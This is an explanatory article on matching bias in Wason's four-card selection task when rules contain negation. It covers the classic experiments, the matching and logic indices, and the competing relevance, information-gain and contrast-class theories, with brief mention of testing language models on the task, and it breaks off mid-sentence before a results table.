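# Matching bias in people and language models when instructions contain negation

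## The four-card task and how negation reveals matching

Matching bias is the tendency to choose or attend to the cases that a rule mentions, whether or not the rule negates them. For example, a person who has to check the rule "if there is an A on one side of the card, there is not a 3 on the other" tends to look at the A and the 3, much as if the rule had no "not". The psychologist Jonathan Evans first reported the effect in 1972. In *Matching Bias in Conditional Reasoning*, Evans (1998) reviewed the next 25 years of research and judged the effect highly robust, although psychologists still disagree about its cause. Researchers have since looked for the same tendency in language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, which people routinely give rules about what to do and what not to do.

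The best-known test for matching bias is a logic puzzle with four cards.

### The selection task

The British psychologist Peter Wason introduced the puzzle, now called the Wason selection task, in 1966. Four cards lie on a table, showing A, B, 3 and 4. The experimenter explains that every card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, then states the rule "If a card has an A on one side, it has a 3 on the other", or "If A then 3" for short. The participant must pick all the cards, and only the cards, that need to be turned over to find out whether the rule is true or false.

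A rule of this form is a conditional. Its "if" part is the antecedent and its "then" part is the consequent. Each visible card face makes one of these parts true or false, which gives every card a logical role:

- TA, the card on which the antecedent is true (here the A);
- FA, the card on which the antecedent is false (here the B);
- TC, the card on which the consequent is true (here the 3); and
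- FC, the card on which the consequent is false (here the 4).

Many papers write p and q instead, but some use these letters for the items in the rule and others for the logical roles. When a rule contains "not", the same letter can therefore refer to different cards in different papers.

Only one combination can break "If A then 3": an A paired with a number other than 3. The A card might have a 4 on its back, so the participant must turn it over. The 4 card might have an A on its back, so the participant must turn that over too. The B card is safe to leave, because the rule covers only cards with an A. The 3 card is also safe to leave, and this is the step that people find hard. If its back shows an A, the card fits the rule, and if its back shows some other letter, the rule does not apply to it. The correct answer is therefore A and 4, or TA and FC. (This assumes that the rule runs in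 one direction. Someone who takes it to mean "A and 3 always go together" would have reason to turn over all four cards.)

Stahl, Klauer and Erdfelder (2008), in *Matching bias in the selection task is not eliminated by explicit negations*, report that usually fewer than 10% of people answer correctly, and that by far the most frequent choices are the A card alone and the A and 3 cards together. Manktelow (1979), in *The Role of Content in Reasoning*, a doctoral thesis that Evans supervised, pooled the choices of 369 people from ten early papers. Of these, 39.0% chose both named cards, 25.7% chose the first named card alone and 9.2% chose the correct pair. *The Wason Selection Task*, a later meta-analysis by Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017), found a higher correct share. Across 104 experiments with abstract rules, 19% of responses were the correct pair, 39% were both named cards and 36%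 were the first named card alone. These percentages cover only the four selections that the early studies reported, which raises every figure slightly. Even so, the 10% figure is best treated as a rough norm.

People seem to fail the task even when they know what would break the rule. In an experiment that Wason published in 1968, participants first judged complete letter–number pairs, with the hint that only one pair made the rule false. All of them identified that pair. They then went back to the four cards and chose almost exactly as an untrained control group did.

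The rule's content makes a large difference, however. Deontic rules oblige or forbid an action (for example, anyone who drinks beer must be over 19), whereas descriptive rules state a generalization. In the 80 experiments with deontic rules that Ragni and colleagues collected, the correct pair made up 64% of the same four selections. Because realistic content also tends to suppress matching, the basic demonstrations of matching bias use arbitrary letters and numbers. Evans still considered the reasons for this suppression unclear in 1998.

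Wason explained the common errors by proposing that people try to show that the rule is true and neglect to look for cases that would show it to be false. Here, confirmation bias means choosing the TA and TC cards, which are the A and the 3 for the rule "If A then 3". Those are also the two items named in the rule, so a person who simply picked the matching cards would make the same choice. With an affirmative rule, the two explanations therefore can't be separated, however much data is collected.

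### Adding "not" to the rule

Adding "not" to the rule makes it possible to distinguish matching from logical reasoning. Negating the consequent swaps the logical roles of the two number cards, and negating the antecedent swaps those of the two letter cards, but the rule still mentions the same letter and number. Psychologists call the full set of four rules the negations paradigm. The table below gives each card's role and the choice that follows from each way of responding.

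| Rule | TA | FA | TC | FC | Correct choice (TA, FC) | Confirming choice (TA, TC) | Matching choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If A then 3 | A | B | 3 | 4 | A, 4 | A, 3 | A, 3 |
| If A then not 3 | A | B | 4 | 3 | A, 3 | A, 4 | A, 3 |
| If not A then 3 | B | A | 3 | 4 | B, 4 | B, 3 | A, 3 |
| If not A then not 3 | B | A | 4 | 3 | B, 3 | B, 4 | A, 3 |

The matching choice is the same in every row, and the other two change with the negation. For "If not A then 3", the matching choice contains neither of the correct cards. For "If A then not 3", the matching choice is the correct one. An A with a 3 on the other side would break this rule, so the A and the 3 are the cards to turn over. A high score on that rule therefore doesn't prove good reasoning. Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, likewise note that a preference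 for the matching card can raise a model's accuracy.

In a 1975 experiment, Wason and Evans gave the same 24 people both "If A then 3" and "If A then not 3". On the affirmative rule, nobody chose the correct pair and 12 people chose the two named cards. On the negative rule, 15 people chose the named cards, which were now correct, and nobody chose the confirming pair. Manktelow points out that this is awkward for any theory that says these people understood the task, because they would have had to grasp its logic on the negative rule and lose it a minute later on the affirmative rule, which has no negation and so should be easier.

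### The first experiments

Evans (1972) used a construction task instead of the four cards. As Manktelow describes it, each participant received all four forms of rule, which concerned coloured shapes, and had to build pairs of items that would make each rule true or false. Participants continued until they thought no more such pairs existed. Evans could then treat any pair a participant never built as one they considered irrelevant, without having suggested irrelevance to them.

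Nearly everyone built the pair with a true antecedent and a true consequent as a case that fits the rule, for all four forms. Most people also correctly built the pair with a true antecedent and a false consequent as a case that breaks it. This suggests that they had noticed the word "not", since missing it would have led them to build the wrong pairs. The bias appeared in the pairs with a false antecedent, which people usually left out when the antecedent was affirmative and usually built when it was negative. A false antecedent for "If A then 3" is a B, which the rule does not mention, while a false antecedent for "If not A then 3" is an A, which the rule does mention. Participants even tended to offer the pair of A and 3 as a case that breaks "If not A then 3", although a rule about cards without an A cannot fail on a card that has one.

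Evans repeated the study in 1975, but had participants sort ready-made pairs into true, false and irrelevant instead of constructing their own. The results were almost identical, so having to construct the pairs had not caused the bias.

Evans and Lynch (1973), in *Matching Bias in the Selection Task*, applied the design to Wason's cards. They reasoned that people who seek to verify should choose TA and TC on every rule, whichever items those are. People who match should choose the card in each logical role more often when the rule names its item than when it doesn't. The FC card, for instance, is a 3 on the two rules with a negated consequent and a 4 on the other two.

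The results favoured matching on four independent measures. Each role falls to a matching card on two rules and to a mismatching card on the other two, so adding up the choices over all four rules cancels the effect of matching. These totals showed no sign of a bias towards verification. Participants chose FC more often than TC, the reverse of what someone trying to confirm the rule would do, and the correct pair was the most common combination. Manktelow adds that matching affected the letter cards much less than the number cards. The experiment undermined Wason's explanation, but it also showed some tendency towards the logical answer alongside the matching bias.

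### Measuring matching and logic

Later researchers summarized such results with three numbers. The versions below follow Stahl and colleagues, who took them from earlier work by Evans and others.

- The antecedent matching index is the number of choices of the matching letter card minus the number of choices of the mismatching letter card, per person, averaged over the four rules.
- The consequent matching index does the same for the number cards.
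- The logic index adds 1 for each correct card chosen (TA or FC) and subtracts 1 for each incorrect card chosen (FA or TC), again averaged over the four rules.

With one puzzle per person, the matching indices run from −1 to 1 and the logic index from −2 to 2. (Some studies give each person four puzzles and add up the scores, so that their matching indices run from −4 to 4.)

Three ideal responders show what the numbers can distinguish.

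| Responder | Cards chosen | Antecedent matching index | Consequent matching index | Logic index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure matcher | A and 3 on every rule | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Perfect logician | TA and FC | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Pure confirmer | TA and TC | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The logician scores 0 on both matching indices because TA and FC are matching cards on half of the rules and mismatching cards on the other half. The confirmer also scores 0 on both because the same is true of TA and TC, so only the logic index separates these two. The matcher's logic index is 0 because its scores on the four rules cancel out: 0 for "If A then 3", 2 for "If A then not 3", −2 for "If not A then 3" and 0 for "If not A then not 3".

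Real people fall between these types. In their first experiment, Stahl and colleagues gave 1,326 people on the internet one puzzle each, with one of the four rules. The antecedent matching index was 0.19, the consequent matching index 0.25 and the logic index 0.43, all reliably above zero. But the antecedent matching index varied by rule. On the two rules with an affirmative antecedent, participants strongly preferred the named letter, and the index works out at 0.55 and 0.64. On the two rules with a negated antecedent, they preferred the unnamed letter, which was the logically relevant one, and the index works out at −0.30 and −0.12. The positive average means that naming a letter makes people more likely to choose it, even though they don't always choose it.

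The pattern is clearer for the number cards, where adding "not" to the rule reversed the logical roles of the 3 and the 4 but barely changed people's choices. With the rule "If A then 3", 50% of people chose the 3 and 19% chose the 4. With "If A then not 3", 56% chose the 3 and 18% chose the 4.

The indices also give the same score, 0 on all three, to the pure confirmer and to someone who turned over all four cards every time. Counting how many people chose each pair and no other card, which the same experiment allows, would tell them apart.

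| Rule | People | Chose the correct pair | Chose the confirming pair | Chose the matching pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If A then 3 | 336 | 4% | 31% | 31% (same pair as confirming) |
| If A then not 3 | 300 | 41% | 3% | 41% (same pair as correct) |
| If not A then 3 | 341 | 12% | 11% | 12% |
| If not A then not 3 | 349 | 8% | 15% | 18% |

Negating the consequent cut the share of people choosing the confirming pair from 31% to 3%, which is hard to reconcile with a general urge to confirm. It also raised the share of correct answers roughly tenfold, from 12 of 336 people to 124 of 300. Responses to rules with a negated antecedent were much more mixed. No pair dominated, and on "If not A then 3" the most common response was the B card alone. Matching also influences responses to these rules, but it is clearly not the only influence.

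### How a card can show "not"

In the standard puzzle, the card that stands for "not A" shows another letter, such as B. This is implicit negation. Neither the letter A nor the word "not" appears on the card, so the participant has to work out that B counts as "not A". Experimenters can instead use explicit negation by printing "a letter which is not A" on the card. The card's logical role is the same, but the participant no longer has to work this out.

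The distinction became important because researchers can use it to test explanations of the effect. If people pass over the B because they don't see how it relates to the rule, explicit wording on the cards should remove the bias. If the bias comes from how people interpret or test a rule containing "not", the wording should matter much less. Evans concluded in 1998 that matching depends almost entirely on implicit negation, but Stahl and colleagues later disputed this.

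### Two kinds of language model

The negations paradigm needs only text, so researchers can give it to a language model with little change, using a prompt that contains the rule, the four cards and the question of which ones to turn over. How a model responds may depend on its training. Every language model first learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. An instruction-tuned model is trained further on requests and suitable responses, so that it answers a question rather than merely continuing the text. A reasoning model has usually had this training too, and further training that rewards correct final answers and teaches it to write out intermediate steps before it responds.

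The difference affects what an experiment measures. In the basic version of their test, Abe and colleagues initially allowed the instruction-tuned models ten tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one), enough to state the chosen cards and little else. They gave the reasoning models 6,000 tokens, and more if they ran out, so those models could consider each card in turn. In a separate condition, they also gave the instruction-tuned models 6,000 tokens and prompted them to work step by step.

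## The view that matching is a quick judgement of relevance

Evans argues that matching bias arises before deliberate thought begins, when unconscious rules of thumb, called heuristics, make some cards seem relevant to the rule and leave the others unnoticed. On his account, most people don't reason their way to a choice of cards. His heuristic-analytic theory is named for its two stages. A quick heuristic stage determines what a person attends to, and a slower analytic stage of conscious thought can work only on what the person has already noticed.

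### The "if" and "not" heuristics

Evans proposed two heuristics, each tied to a word in the rule. The "if" heuristic directs attention to cases in which the antecedent is true, because "if" prompts the listener to suppose that it is. The "not" heuristic directs attention to the thing negated, which reflects how people normally use the word. Someone who says "I haven't seen the film" is still talking about the film. Likewise, "there is not a 3" is a statement about the 3, so people overlook the 4 card.

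The two heuristics together explain the uneven results on letter and number cards. With "If A then 3", the A is both the named letter and the one that makes the antecedent true. With "If not A then 3", the heuristics conflict, because the "if" heuristic makes the B seem relevant and the "not" heuristic makes the A seem relevant. The number cards involve no such conflict, because the 3 is the topic whether or not the rule negates it. This fits Stahl and colleagues' first experiment, in which negating the antecedent turned people's preference for the named letter into a mild preference for the other one, while negating the consequent barely changed their choice of number.

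The theory can also explain two earlier results. Wason's participants chose the wrong cards even though they knew which pair breaks the rule, but if they never considered the 4 card, they would not have applied that knowledge to it. And people who succeed on "If A then not 3" but fail on "If A then 3" need not understand the first rule better, because they attend to the A and the 3 both times.

In Evans's early version, reasoning plays no part in choosing the cards. People can still give reasons for their choices, but Lucas (2007), in a thesis on the theory, describes this analytic thinking as merely rationalizing decisions that the heuristics have already prompted. To look for evidence of this, Evans measured how long people inspected each card in 1996, and reported that they spent longer on the cards they went on to choose. This suggests that people don't weigh all four cards evenly before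 deciding, but they could have spent the extra time either justifying a choice they had already made or working out whether to make it.

### Relevance as effect and effort

Evans listed things that make a card seem relevant but did not define relevance. Sperber, Cara and Girotto (1995) tried to define it in *Relevance theory explains the selection task*. They combined Evans's idea that the task draws out intuitions about relevance with a general theory of communication that Sperber had developed with Deirdre Wilson. In that theory, information is more relevant to a person the more it changes what they believe (its effect) and the less work it takes to process (its effort). For example, a traveller who wants the next train to Manchester learns more from "it leaves at 5.30" than from "it leaves some time after 4", so the first is more relevant. "It leaves 7,500 seconds after 3.25" gives the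 same information as "it leaves at 5.30" but is less relevant because the traveller has to do a sum.

Listeners assume that a speaker has made a remark worth their attention. They therefore draw conclusions from it in the order in which these come to mind, and stop once the remark seems relevant enough. Sperber and colleagues argue that participants treat the rule in the same way, then choose the cards that would test whichever conclusion they stopped at. For "If A then 3", there are three main stopping points:

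- a card with an A will also have a 3, which leads people to choose the A alone;
- there are some cards with both an A and a 3, which leads them to choose the A and the 3; and
- there are no cards with an A and without a 3, which leads them to choose the A and the 4, the correct answer.

The second conclusion does not follow in formal logic, because a rule about cards with an A can be true when no such card exists. In ordinary conversation, though, people rarely state a rule about things that don't exist. The first two conclusions come easily, and an abstract puzzle gives people little reason to look further, so most stop there. Those two conclusions are also the two most common answers.

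"If A then not 3" is different because it simply forbids an A with a 3. As Stahl and colleagues summarize the argument, the "not" reduces the effort of thinking about the case that would break the rule. Sperber and colleagues put the share of correct answers on such rules at about 60%. They also cite a 1970 experiment in which almost 80% of people succeeded when the rule was that a card could not have a vowel on one side and an odd number on the other. The correct cards are again the named ones, so this result is weaker support than it looks.

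The two versions differ in how much thinking they attribute to people. Evans holds that a word in the rule draws attention to a card, whereas Sperber and colleagues hold that people make real inferences, but unconsciously and as part of understanding the sentence. On their account, a small minority go on to reflect on what would make the rule true or false. This second version gives a reason why wording and context matter. But Sperber and colleagues explicitly apply their argument about "not" only to rules with a negated consequent, so it offers less help with "If not A then 3". Their version also needs a way to predict which conclusions will be easy to reach. Oaksford and Chater (1995), in *Information gain explains relevance which explains the selection task*, replied that the explanation lies in a measure of how much information each card can be expected to provide.

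A quick sense of relevance may also serve people better than their scores on the task suggest. Sperber and colleagues calculate how often someone would judge the rule correctly after turning over only the A card. The person is right if the A card breaks the rule, or if neither the A card nor the 4 card does. If the A card breaks the rule with probability *a* and the 4 card independently does so with probability *c*, the chance of being right is *a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*), which is 0.75 when *a* and *c* are both one half. It is higher whenever the A card is more likely than the 4 card to break the rule, as it usually would be outside the laboratory. More than 90% of people include the A card in their choice, but most of them are scored as wrong because the task requires all the useful cards and no others. People almost never face that demand in daily life, where they can look at one piece of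 evidence and then decide whether they need another.

### Which cases people call irrelevant

The most direct evidence for a judgement of relevance comes from experiments that let people say that a case is irrelevant. In Evans's early studies, people tended to leave out or set aside pairs that the rule did not mention. Nakamura and Kawaguchi (2016), in *People Like Logical Truth*, report full figures from a later experiment of this kind. They showed 27 Japanese students a rule and a letter–number pair, and asked whether the rule was true of the pair, false of it, or neither. The students judged all four pairs against all four forms of rule, eight times each with different letters and numbers. The table shows how often they answered "neither" for pairs in which both items matched the rule and for pairs in which no item matched.

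| Role of the pair | Both items named in the rule | Neither item named in the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Antecedent true, consequent true | 0% | 18% |
| Antecedent true, consequent false | 4% | 15% |
| Antecedent false, consequent true | 59% | 84% |
| Antecedent false, consequent false | 57% | 79% |

In every row, people were more likely to dismiss the pair that the rule did not mention. Confusion caused by extra negations can't be the whole reason, because in the bottom row people dismissed more pairs under the plain rule "If A then 3" (79%) than under "If not A then not 3" (57%).

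The effect of "if" is even larger. Averaged over all the rules and pairs, the students answered "neither" 73% of the time when the antecedent was false and 8% of the time when it was true. The "if" heuristic predicts this, but so does the reading of a conditional that many philosophers and psychologists would call correct, on which a rule about cards with an A has no bearing on a card with a B. The meaning of the rule can therefore explain the antecedent effect without a heuristic, but it can't fully explain the matching effect.

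Relevance also leaves part of the pattern unexplained. Once a pair seems relevant, a person still has to decide whether the rule is true or false of it. When the students saw an A with a 3 under the rule "If not A then 3", 35% answered "false" and 6% "true". Under "If not A then not 3", 10% answered "false" and 32% "true". Both rules name the A and the 3, so some further process must have taken the second "not" into account. These students may have read the rule as running in both directions.

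Nakamura and Kawaguchi had also told the students to think carefully and logically and to take as long as they needed, but the students still showed matching bias. Evans could answer that thinking slowly doesn't help when people have already chosen what to think about from a quick first impression. Still, the result means that matching alone doesn't show that someone answered quickly.

### Printing "not" on the cards

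Evans, Clibbens and Rood tested the account in 1996 by giving people selection tasks with all four forms of rule and explicit negations on the cards. The matching bias disappeared. They interpreted this to mean that the unmentioned cards normally seem irrelevant only because people don't see that they relate to the rule.

This is the strongest single result for the relevance account. Stahl and colleagues list several rival theories that have trouble explaining it, and add that only Evans's account, and perhaps that of Sperber and colleagues, explains it easily. In *Matching Bias in Conditional Reasoning*, Evans likewise concluded that the most successful theories were those in which negation has a local effect, on the card or part of the rule it concerns. These included his own theory and one based on the difficulty of processing negations.

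The result is hard to interpret because the explicit wording changes two things at once. People no longer have to infer that a B counts as "not A", and the letter A now appears on both letter cards. The bias could disappear because the inference has become unnecessary, or because every card now matches the rule and so matching no longer favours any of them. These are different mechanisms, and Evans's theory allows for either.

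The other difficulty is the sample, which Stahl and colleagues describe as relatively small. They found no published replication of the experiment in the following twelve years, although many researchers had repeated the basic matching effect. A small experiment can easily miss a weakened bias, and their own larger replication found that explicit negations reduced matching without eliminating it.

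### Other kinds of rule and realistic content

In Evans's theory, "if" and "not" have separate effects, so the effect of "not" should also appear in rules without "if". Earlier research had suggested that matching might occur only with conditionals. *The influence of linguistic form on reasoning* (Evans, 1999) reports two experiments in which participants constructed or identified true and false cases of several kinds of rule. Matching occurred with all of them, including universal statements ("every card with an A has a 3"), disjunctions ("there is an A or there is a 3") and negated conjunctions ("there is not both an A and a 3"). A third experiment found matching across a similar range of rules in the selection task, with "only if" rules replacing the universal statements.

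These results make it unlikely that matching is a peculiarity of how people understand "if". In the first two experiments, however, matching appeared mostly when people had to find cases that make the rule false, and much less when they had to find cases that make it true. A heuristic that worked before any reasoning, simply because the rule had named an item, should influence both tasks. A defender of the account might reply that people think of a case that fits the rule so easily that they don't need to rely on relevance. This is plausible, but it means that the influence of matching depends on the person's goal.

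Realistic content generally suppresses matching, which is even harder for the theory to explain. If hearing "not X" always makes X the topic, it should do so for beer and train tickets as much as for letters and numbers. Oaksford (2015), in *Imaging deductive reasoning and the new paradigm*, argues that people usually have little trouble working out which alternatives a "not" leaves open. Someone who hears "not an even number" immediately thinks of an odd one, and the bias disappears with rules of that kind even though the material is abstract. "Not a 3", by contrast, leaves open every other number. On this view, matching is common in the laboratory because puzzles remove the clues people normally use, and it is not a major source of error in everyday reasoning.

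Drawing on relevance theory, Sperber and colleagues suggest that people expect very little from the rule in an artificial puzzle, so they settle for the first conclusion that comes to mind. A story can give them a reason to look further. In four experiments, they varied the rule and its context and were able to get correct answers with descriptive rules, without relying on rules about duties or permissions. However, they point out that realism is not enough by itself, since several familiar, concrete versions of the task failed to improve performance. Making people less likely to choose the named items does not necessarily lead them to the right answer.

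### Brain imaging and inhibition

If matching is an automatic first response, people who avoid it may have to suppress it. Several researchers have looked for signs of this in the brain, and Oaksford reviews the main studies. In 2000, Olivier Houdé and colleagues used positron emission tomography, which tracks brain activity with a radioactive tracer, while people built pairs that would break a rule. At first, the task mainly activated visual areas at the back of the brain. The researchers then trained participants to inhibit the perceptual match, and activity shifted towards the front, which plays a large part in self-control. Jérôme Prado and Ira Noveck later used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks changes in blood oxygen, and varied the number of items that failed to match the rule. As mismatches increased, some frontal regions became more active and interacted less with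 the visual cortex. Prado and Noveck interpreted this as the frontal regions suppressing the matching response.

The results fit a quick response that slower thought has to overrule, but Oaksford gives several reasons for caution. Reading a rule activates visual areas anyway, so activity there need not be the source of a bias. People find it just as hard to ignore a distracting thought when no reasoning is involved, and scanner noise probably makes it harder. A purely perceptual response should also affect true cases as much as false ones, but matching does not. Oaksford helped to develop a rival explanation of matching, so is not a neutral reviewer, but the objections are sound. The scans are better evidence that people exert control during the task than that matching is a perceptual reflex.

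A behavioural study of inhibition has a more basic problem: it can't show that its participants' errors were due to matching. Seyyed Hashemi, Khosrowabadi and Karimi (2022), in *Set-shifting and inhibition interplay affect the rule-matching bias occurrence during conditional reasoning*, gave 30 students a version of the selection task and two standard tests of mental control. One was the Stroop test, in which people name the ink colour of a printed word and ignore the word itself (for example, "blue" in red ink). The other was a card-sorting test in which the sorting rule changes without warning. Students who did better on the selection task also did better on the Stroop test (a correlation of 0.61) and on the sorting test (0.42). But the example rules are affirmative, such as "if A then 7", so matching and confirming lead to the same choice. The students had also practised the task until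 they were at least 60% accurate. The correlations therefore show only that people with good mental control make fewer errors on this puzzle.

### Whether first impressions follow words or logic

The relevance account would be stronger if people's first impressions depended on the words in a rule and not on its logic. Two lines of research on this question support different conclusions.

Before asking the same 27 students to judge whether rules were true or false, Nakamura and Kawaguchi gave them a task that required no logical answer. The students saw a rule for two seconds, then a letter–number pair beside it, and rated how they felt from 1 ("don't like it") to 5 ("like it"). The idea is that an easily processed pair produces a faint feeling of pleasure. All four forms of rule appeared, so the experimenters could separate the effect of matching from that of truth.

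Truth and matching both affected the ratings, but truth mattered much more. Students preferred pairs that made the rule true to pairs that made it false, even when the rule mentioned neither item. By the experimenters' measure, the pair's logical role accounted for about 18% of the variation in ratings and matching for about 1%. Matching made a reliable difference only among pairs that made the rule true, where students liked the pair with both named items best and the pair with neither least. If these ratings are first impressions, they already reflect the meaning of "not", so the "not" heuristic can't be the only process operating before deliberate thought. However, the students had no deadline, so some may have worked out the answer before reporting a feeling.

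Ghasemi, Handley and Stephens (2025), in *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics*, are more sceptical of logical intuition. They examine the finding that when people rate only how believable a conclusion is, their ratings still depend on whether it follows logically. Many psychologists had taken this as evidence for logical intuition. People tend to find a conclusion such as "he has eaten too little" more believable when the premises are "If John is hungry, he has eaten too little" and "John is hungry" than when the first premise is "If John is hungry, he has eaten too much". But the conclusion repeats the premise's wording only in the valid argument, so people could be responding to the repetition instead of the logic.

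Ghasemi and colleagues had used invalid arguments in an earlier study to separate the two, such as "If John is hungry, he has eaten too little; he has eaten too little; so John is hungry". The conclusion doesn't follow, because John might have eaten too little and not be hungry. But the words still match, and people rated matching conclusions as more believable than mismatching ones, just as they did with valid arguments. The newer work adds training in logic. In its first experiment, 202 students judged 64 arguments, some by logic and some by believability, before and after the training. Learning why the invalid but matching arguments fail should stop people from favouring them if their sense of believability rests on logic, but not if they rely on matching words.

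Here "matching" means overlap between the premises and conclusion of an argument, not the choice of cards named in a rule. The earlier result supports Evans's idea that people use word overlap as a low-effort guide to whether things belong together, and that this can look like logical skill. It doesn't establish that the same process leads people to choose the 3 when a rule contains "not 3". It also fits poorly with the liking ratings, in which logic had an effect even when matching was held constant.

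### Where the account can fail

Evans's theory makes two predictions that many of its rivals do not share. The first is that people choose each card independently. If they judge the relevance of each card separately, whether someone picks the 3 should not depend on whether they have picked the A. For example, if 80% of people choose the A and 50% choose the 3, then 40% should choose both (0.8 × 0.5) and 10% should choose the 3 without the A (0.2 × 0.5). Negation should also act on single cards. When "If A then 3" becomes "If A then not 3", the FC card becomes a matching card, so people should choose it more often in every combination, including on its own. If the increase occurs only among people who choose both the A and the 3, they are probably thinking about the pair. That result would count against Evans's version but not against that of Sperber and colleagues, in which people often infer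 something about a combination and then choose both of its cards.

The second prediction is that explicit negation eliminates the bias. When every card's connection to the rule is explicit, both matching indices should fall to zero, and any matching that remains must have another cause.

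## The view that people reason but negation changes what they test

Several psychologists argue that people who choose the named cards have reasoned about the rule, rather than simply matched words and overlooked the other cards. In their view, adding "not" changes either the hypothesis people test or which cards would be most useful for testing it. They disagree about whether this reasoning is a search for informative evidence, an attempt to work out which cases "not A" covers, or a test of the rule's opposite.

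### Looking for the most informative card

Oaksford and Chater (1994), in *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection*, treat the selection task as a choice of which evidence to collect. In strict logic, only a card that could break the rule is worth turning over, but evidence that can't break a rule can still be useful. Someone who suspects that tripe makes people ill might reasonably ask a sick person what they have eaten. No answer could refute the idea, but if sick people keep mentioning tripe, the idea becomes more believable.

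In the model, a person compares two hypotheses. Either the rule holds and every A has a 3 on the other side, or the letters and numbers are unrelated. The person's uncertainty is −Σ *P*(*H*) log₂ *P*(*H*), where *P*(*H*) is the probability of each hypothesis. This is 1 bit when the two are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. A card's value is how much turning it over would reduce this uncertainty, averaged over what might be on the back.

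Suppose the rule is "If A then 3", 10% of cards have an A, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely. The 4 card can't have an A on its back if the rule holds, and has one 10% of the time if letters and numbers are unrelated. Turning it over therefore has a 5% chance of revealing an A, which would refute the rule and remove the whole bit of uncertainty. The other 95% of the time, the probability that the rule holds rises only from 0.50 to 0.53, which leaves 0.998 bits of uncertainty. The expected gain is 1 − 0.95 × 0.998, or about 0.05 bits.

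The value of the TC card depends on how common the consequent is. If it is true of 10% of cards, a TC card would have a true antecedent on its back 68% of the time under the rule and 10% of the time otherwise, so turning it over helps to tell the hypotheses apart. If the consequent is true of half the cards, the figures are 19% and 10%, and the card says little. Oaksford and Chater's equations give these values in bits:

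| Card | Consequent true of 10% of cards | Consequent true of 50% of cards |
|---|---|---|
| TA | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| TC | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| FC | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| FA | 0 | 0 |

The first column represents "If A then 3", because few cards have a 3. The second represents "If A then not 3", because "not 3" covers many numbers. The 3 is the TC card in the first column and the FC card in the second, and in both it is more informative than the 4. A person who wanted only to learn as much as possible would therefore choose the A and the 3 for both rules, as a matcher would.

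The argument depends on what Oaksford and Chater call the rarity assumption, that people normally expect the things named in a rule to be uncommon. Most everyday categories, such as ravens or tables, do apply to only a small share of objects. The model also makes predictions about rules without "not". In experiments by Kris Kirby, a computer had supposedly printed a number from 0 to 1,000 on one side of each card and a plus or minus sign on the other. People chose the FC card more often when the rule concerned any number from 1 to 1,000 than when it concerned only 0. The model predicts this, because the FC card becomes more informative as the antecedent becomes more common.

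Rules with a negated antecedent are harder for this account to explain. If "not A" covers most letters and 3 is rare, anyone can reject "If not A then 3" without turning over a card, just as they can reject the claim that all black things are ravens. Oaksford and Chater assumed that people treat "not A" as rarer than it is, which keeps the rule plausible. The 1994 model also gives the FA card no value, whatever the probabilities. Yet in Stahl and colleagues' first experiment, 17% of people chose the FA card for "If A then 3", where it is the unnamed B, and 33% chose it for "If not A then 3", where it is the A. The model doesn't obviously explain why naming the card would have this effect.

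In *Optimal data selection* (2003), Oaksford and Chater revised the model to allow exceptions to the rule. When they fitted it to each rule separately, it described the results of six earlier experiments well. The best-fitting probability of the consequent was higher when the rule negated it (0.53) than when it did not (0.36), as their theory requires. But when they tried to capture all four rules by adding the same fixed amount to the probability of anything negated, the combined data from the six experiments ruled the model out. A competing model based on logical reasoning did about as badly.

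### Working out what "not A" stands for

The claim that "not A" covers many cases comes from an earlier theory about how people understand negation. Someone who hears that Johnny didn't serve tea will assume he served another drink, probably coffee or a soft drink rather than whisky. The plausible alternatives form a contrast class (also called a contrast set). Oaksford and Stenning (1992), in *Reasoning with conditionals containing negated constituents*, proposed that matching arises when people must construct such a class and the task makes this difficult.

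Stahl and colleagues describe how this would work for "If not A then 3". People first identify the A and the 3, then build the class of all letters other than A and pair that class with the 3. This leaves A as the only letter without a 3, so they wrongly conclude that the rule forbids an A from having one. An A with a 3 on the back would break the rule as they understand it, so they would turn over the A and the 3.

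The same steps could also explain why Nakamura and Kawaguchi's students, when they saw an A with a 3, answered "false" more often than "true" for "If not A then 3" but did the reverse for "If not A then not 3". For the second rule, people would pair all the other letters with numbers other than 3, which leaves the A to go with the 3.

The theory also suggests how to remove the bias. Oaksford and Chater point out that "there is not an A on one side" is ambiguous when every card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, because it could refer to another letter, such as B, or to a number. A rule about vowels and even numbers avoids the problem, since a letter that is not a vowel can only be a consonant. When Oaksford and Stenning used these materials, matching disappeared. But Evans's theory can also explain this result if a clearer contrast makes people notice the unnamed card. Oaksford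 and Chater conceded in 2003 that the two explanations are hard to tell apart, because both imply that people need extra mental work to see why an unnamed card matters.

### Testing the opposite of the rule

The third proposal comes from Evans himself, who suggested in a 2004 book with the psychologist David Over that a negated rule can change people's strategy as well as their attention. As Stahl and colleagues explain the argument, people normally use a positive test strategy, in which they take the rule as given and check what it predicts. When a rule contains "not", some switch to a negative test strategy. They check what the opposite of the rule predicts, and if those predictions hold up, they reject the original rule.

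Most people take "If A then 3" and "If A then not 3" to be opposites. Someone who switches strategy on "If A then not 3" therefore tests "If A then 3" in the usual way, by choosing the A and the 3. These are the cards named in the rule, but the person has understood the "not" and used it to decide what to test.

With "If not A then 3", the same switch leads people away from the named cards, A and 3. The opposite rule is "If not A then not 3", which people would usually test by choosing the B and the 4, and these are also the correct cards for the original rule. The negative test strategy therefore explains matching on "If A then not 3", but does not by itself explain matching on rules that negate the antecedent.

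### The larger test of explicit negation

The 1996 experiment by Evans, Clibbens and Rood was hard to explain under all three accounts, because matching disappeared once the cards showed explicit negations. Printing "a number which is not 3" on a card does not change how many cards the phrase covers, and it should not stop people from building a contrast class for the rule or testing its opposite. Stahl and colleagues therefore set out to repeat the experiment with far more people.

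The researchers ran both experiments online, in English and German, and advertised them as a short logic test with feedback. Each person solved one puzzle, with randomly chosen letters and numbers and no time limit. The researchers rejected repeat entries from the same internet address and excluded anyone who had seen a similar puzzle, had not answered carefully or reported poor command of the language.

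The first experiment used implicit negation throughout. In the second, 2,616 people were divided among eight groups, one for each combination of the four rules and the two kinds of card. Every card now carried a description, even in the implicit groups (for example, "the letter B"). Stahl and colleagues report these average scores:

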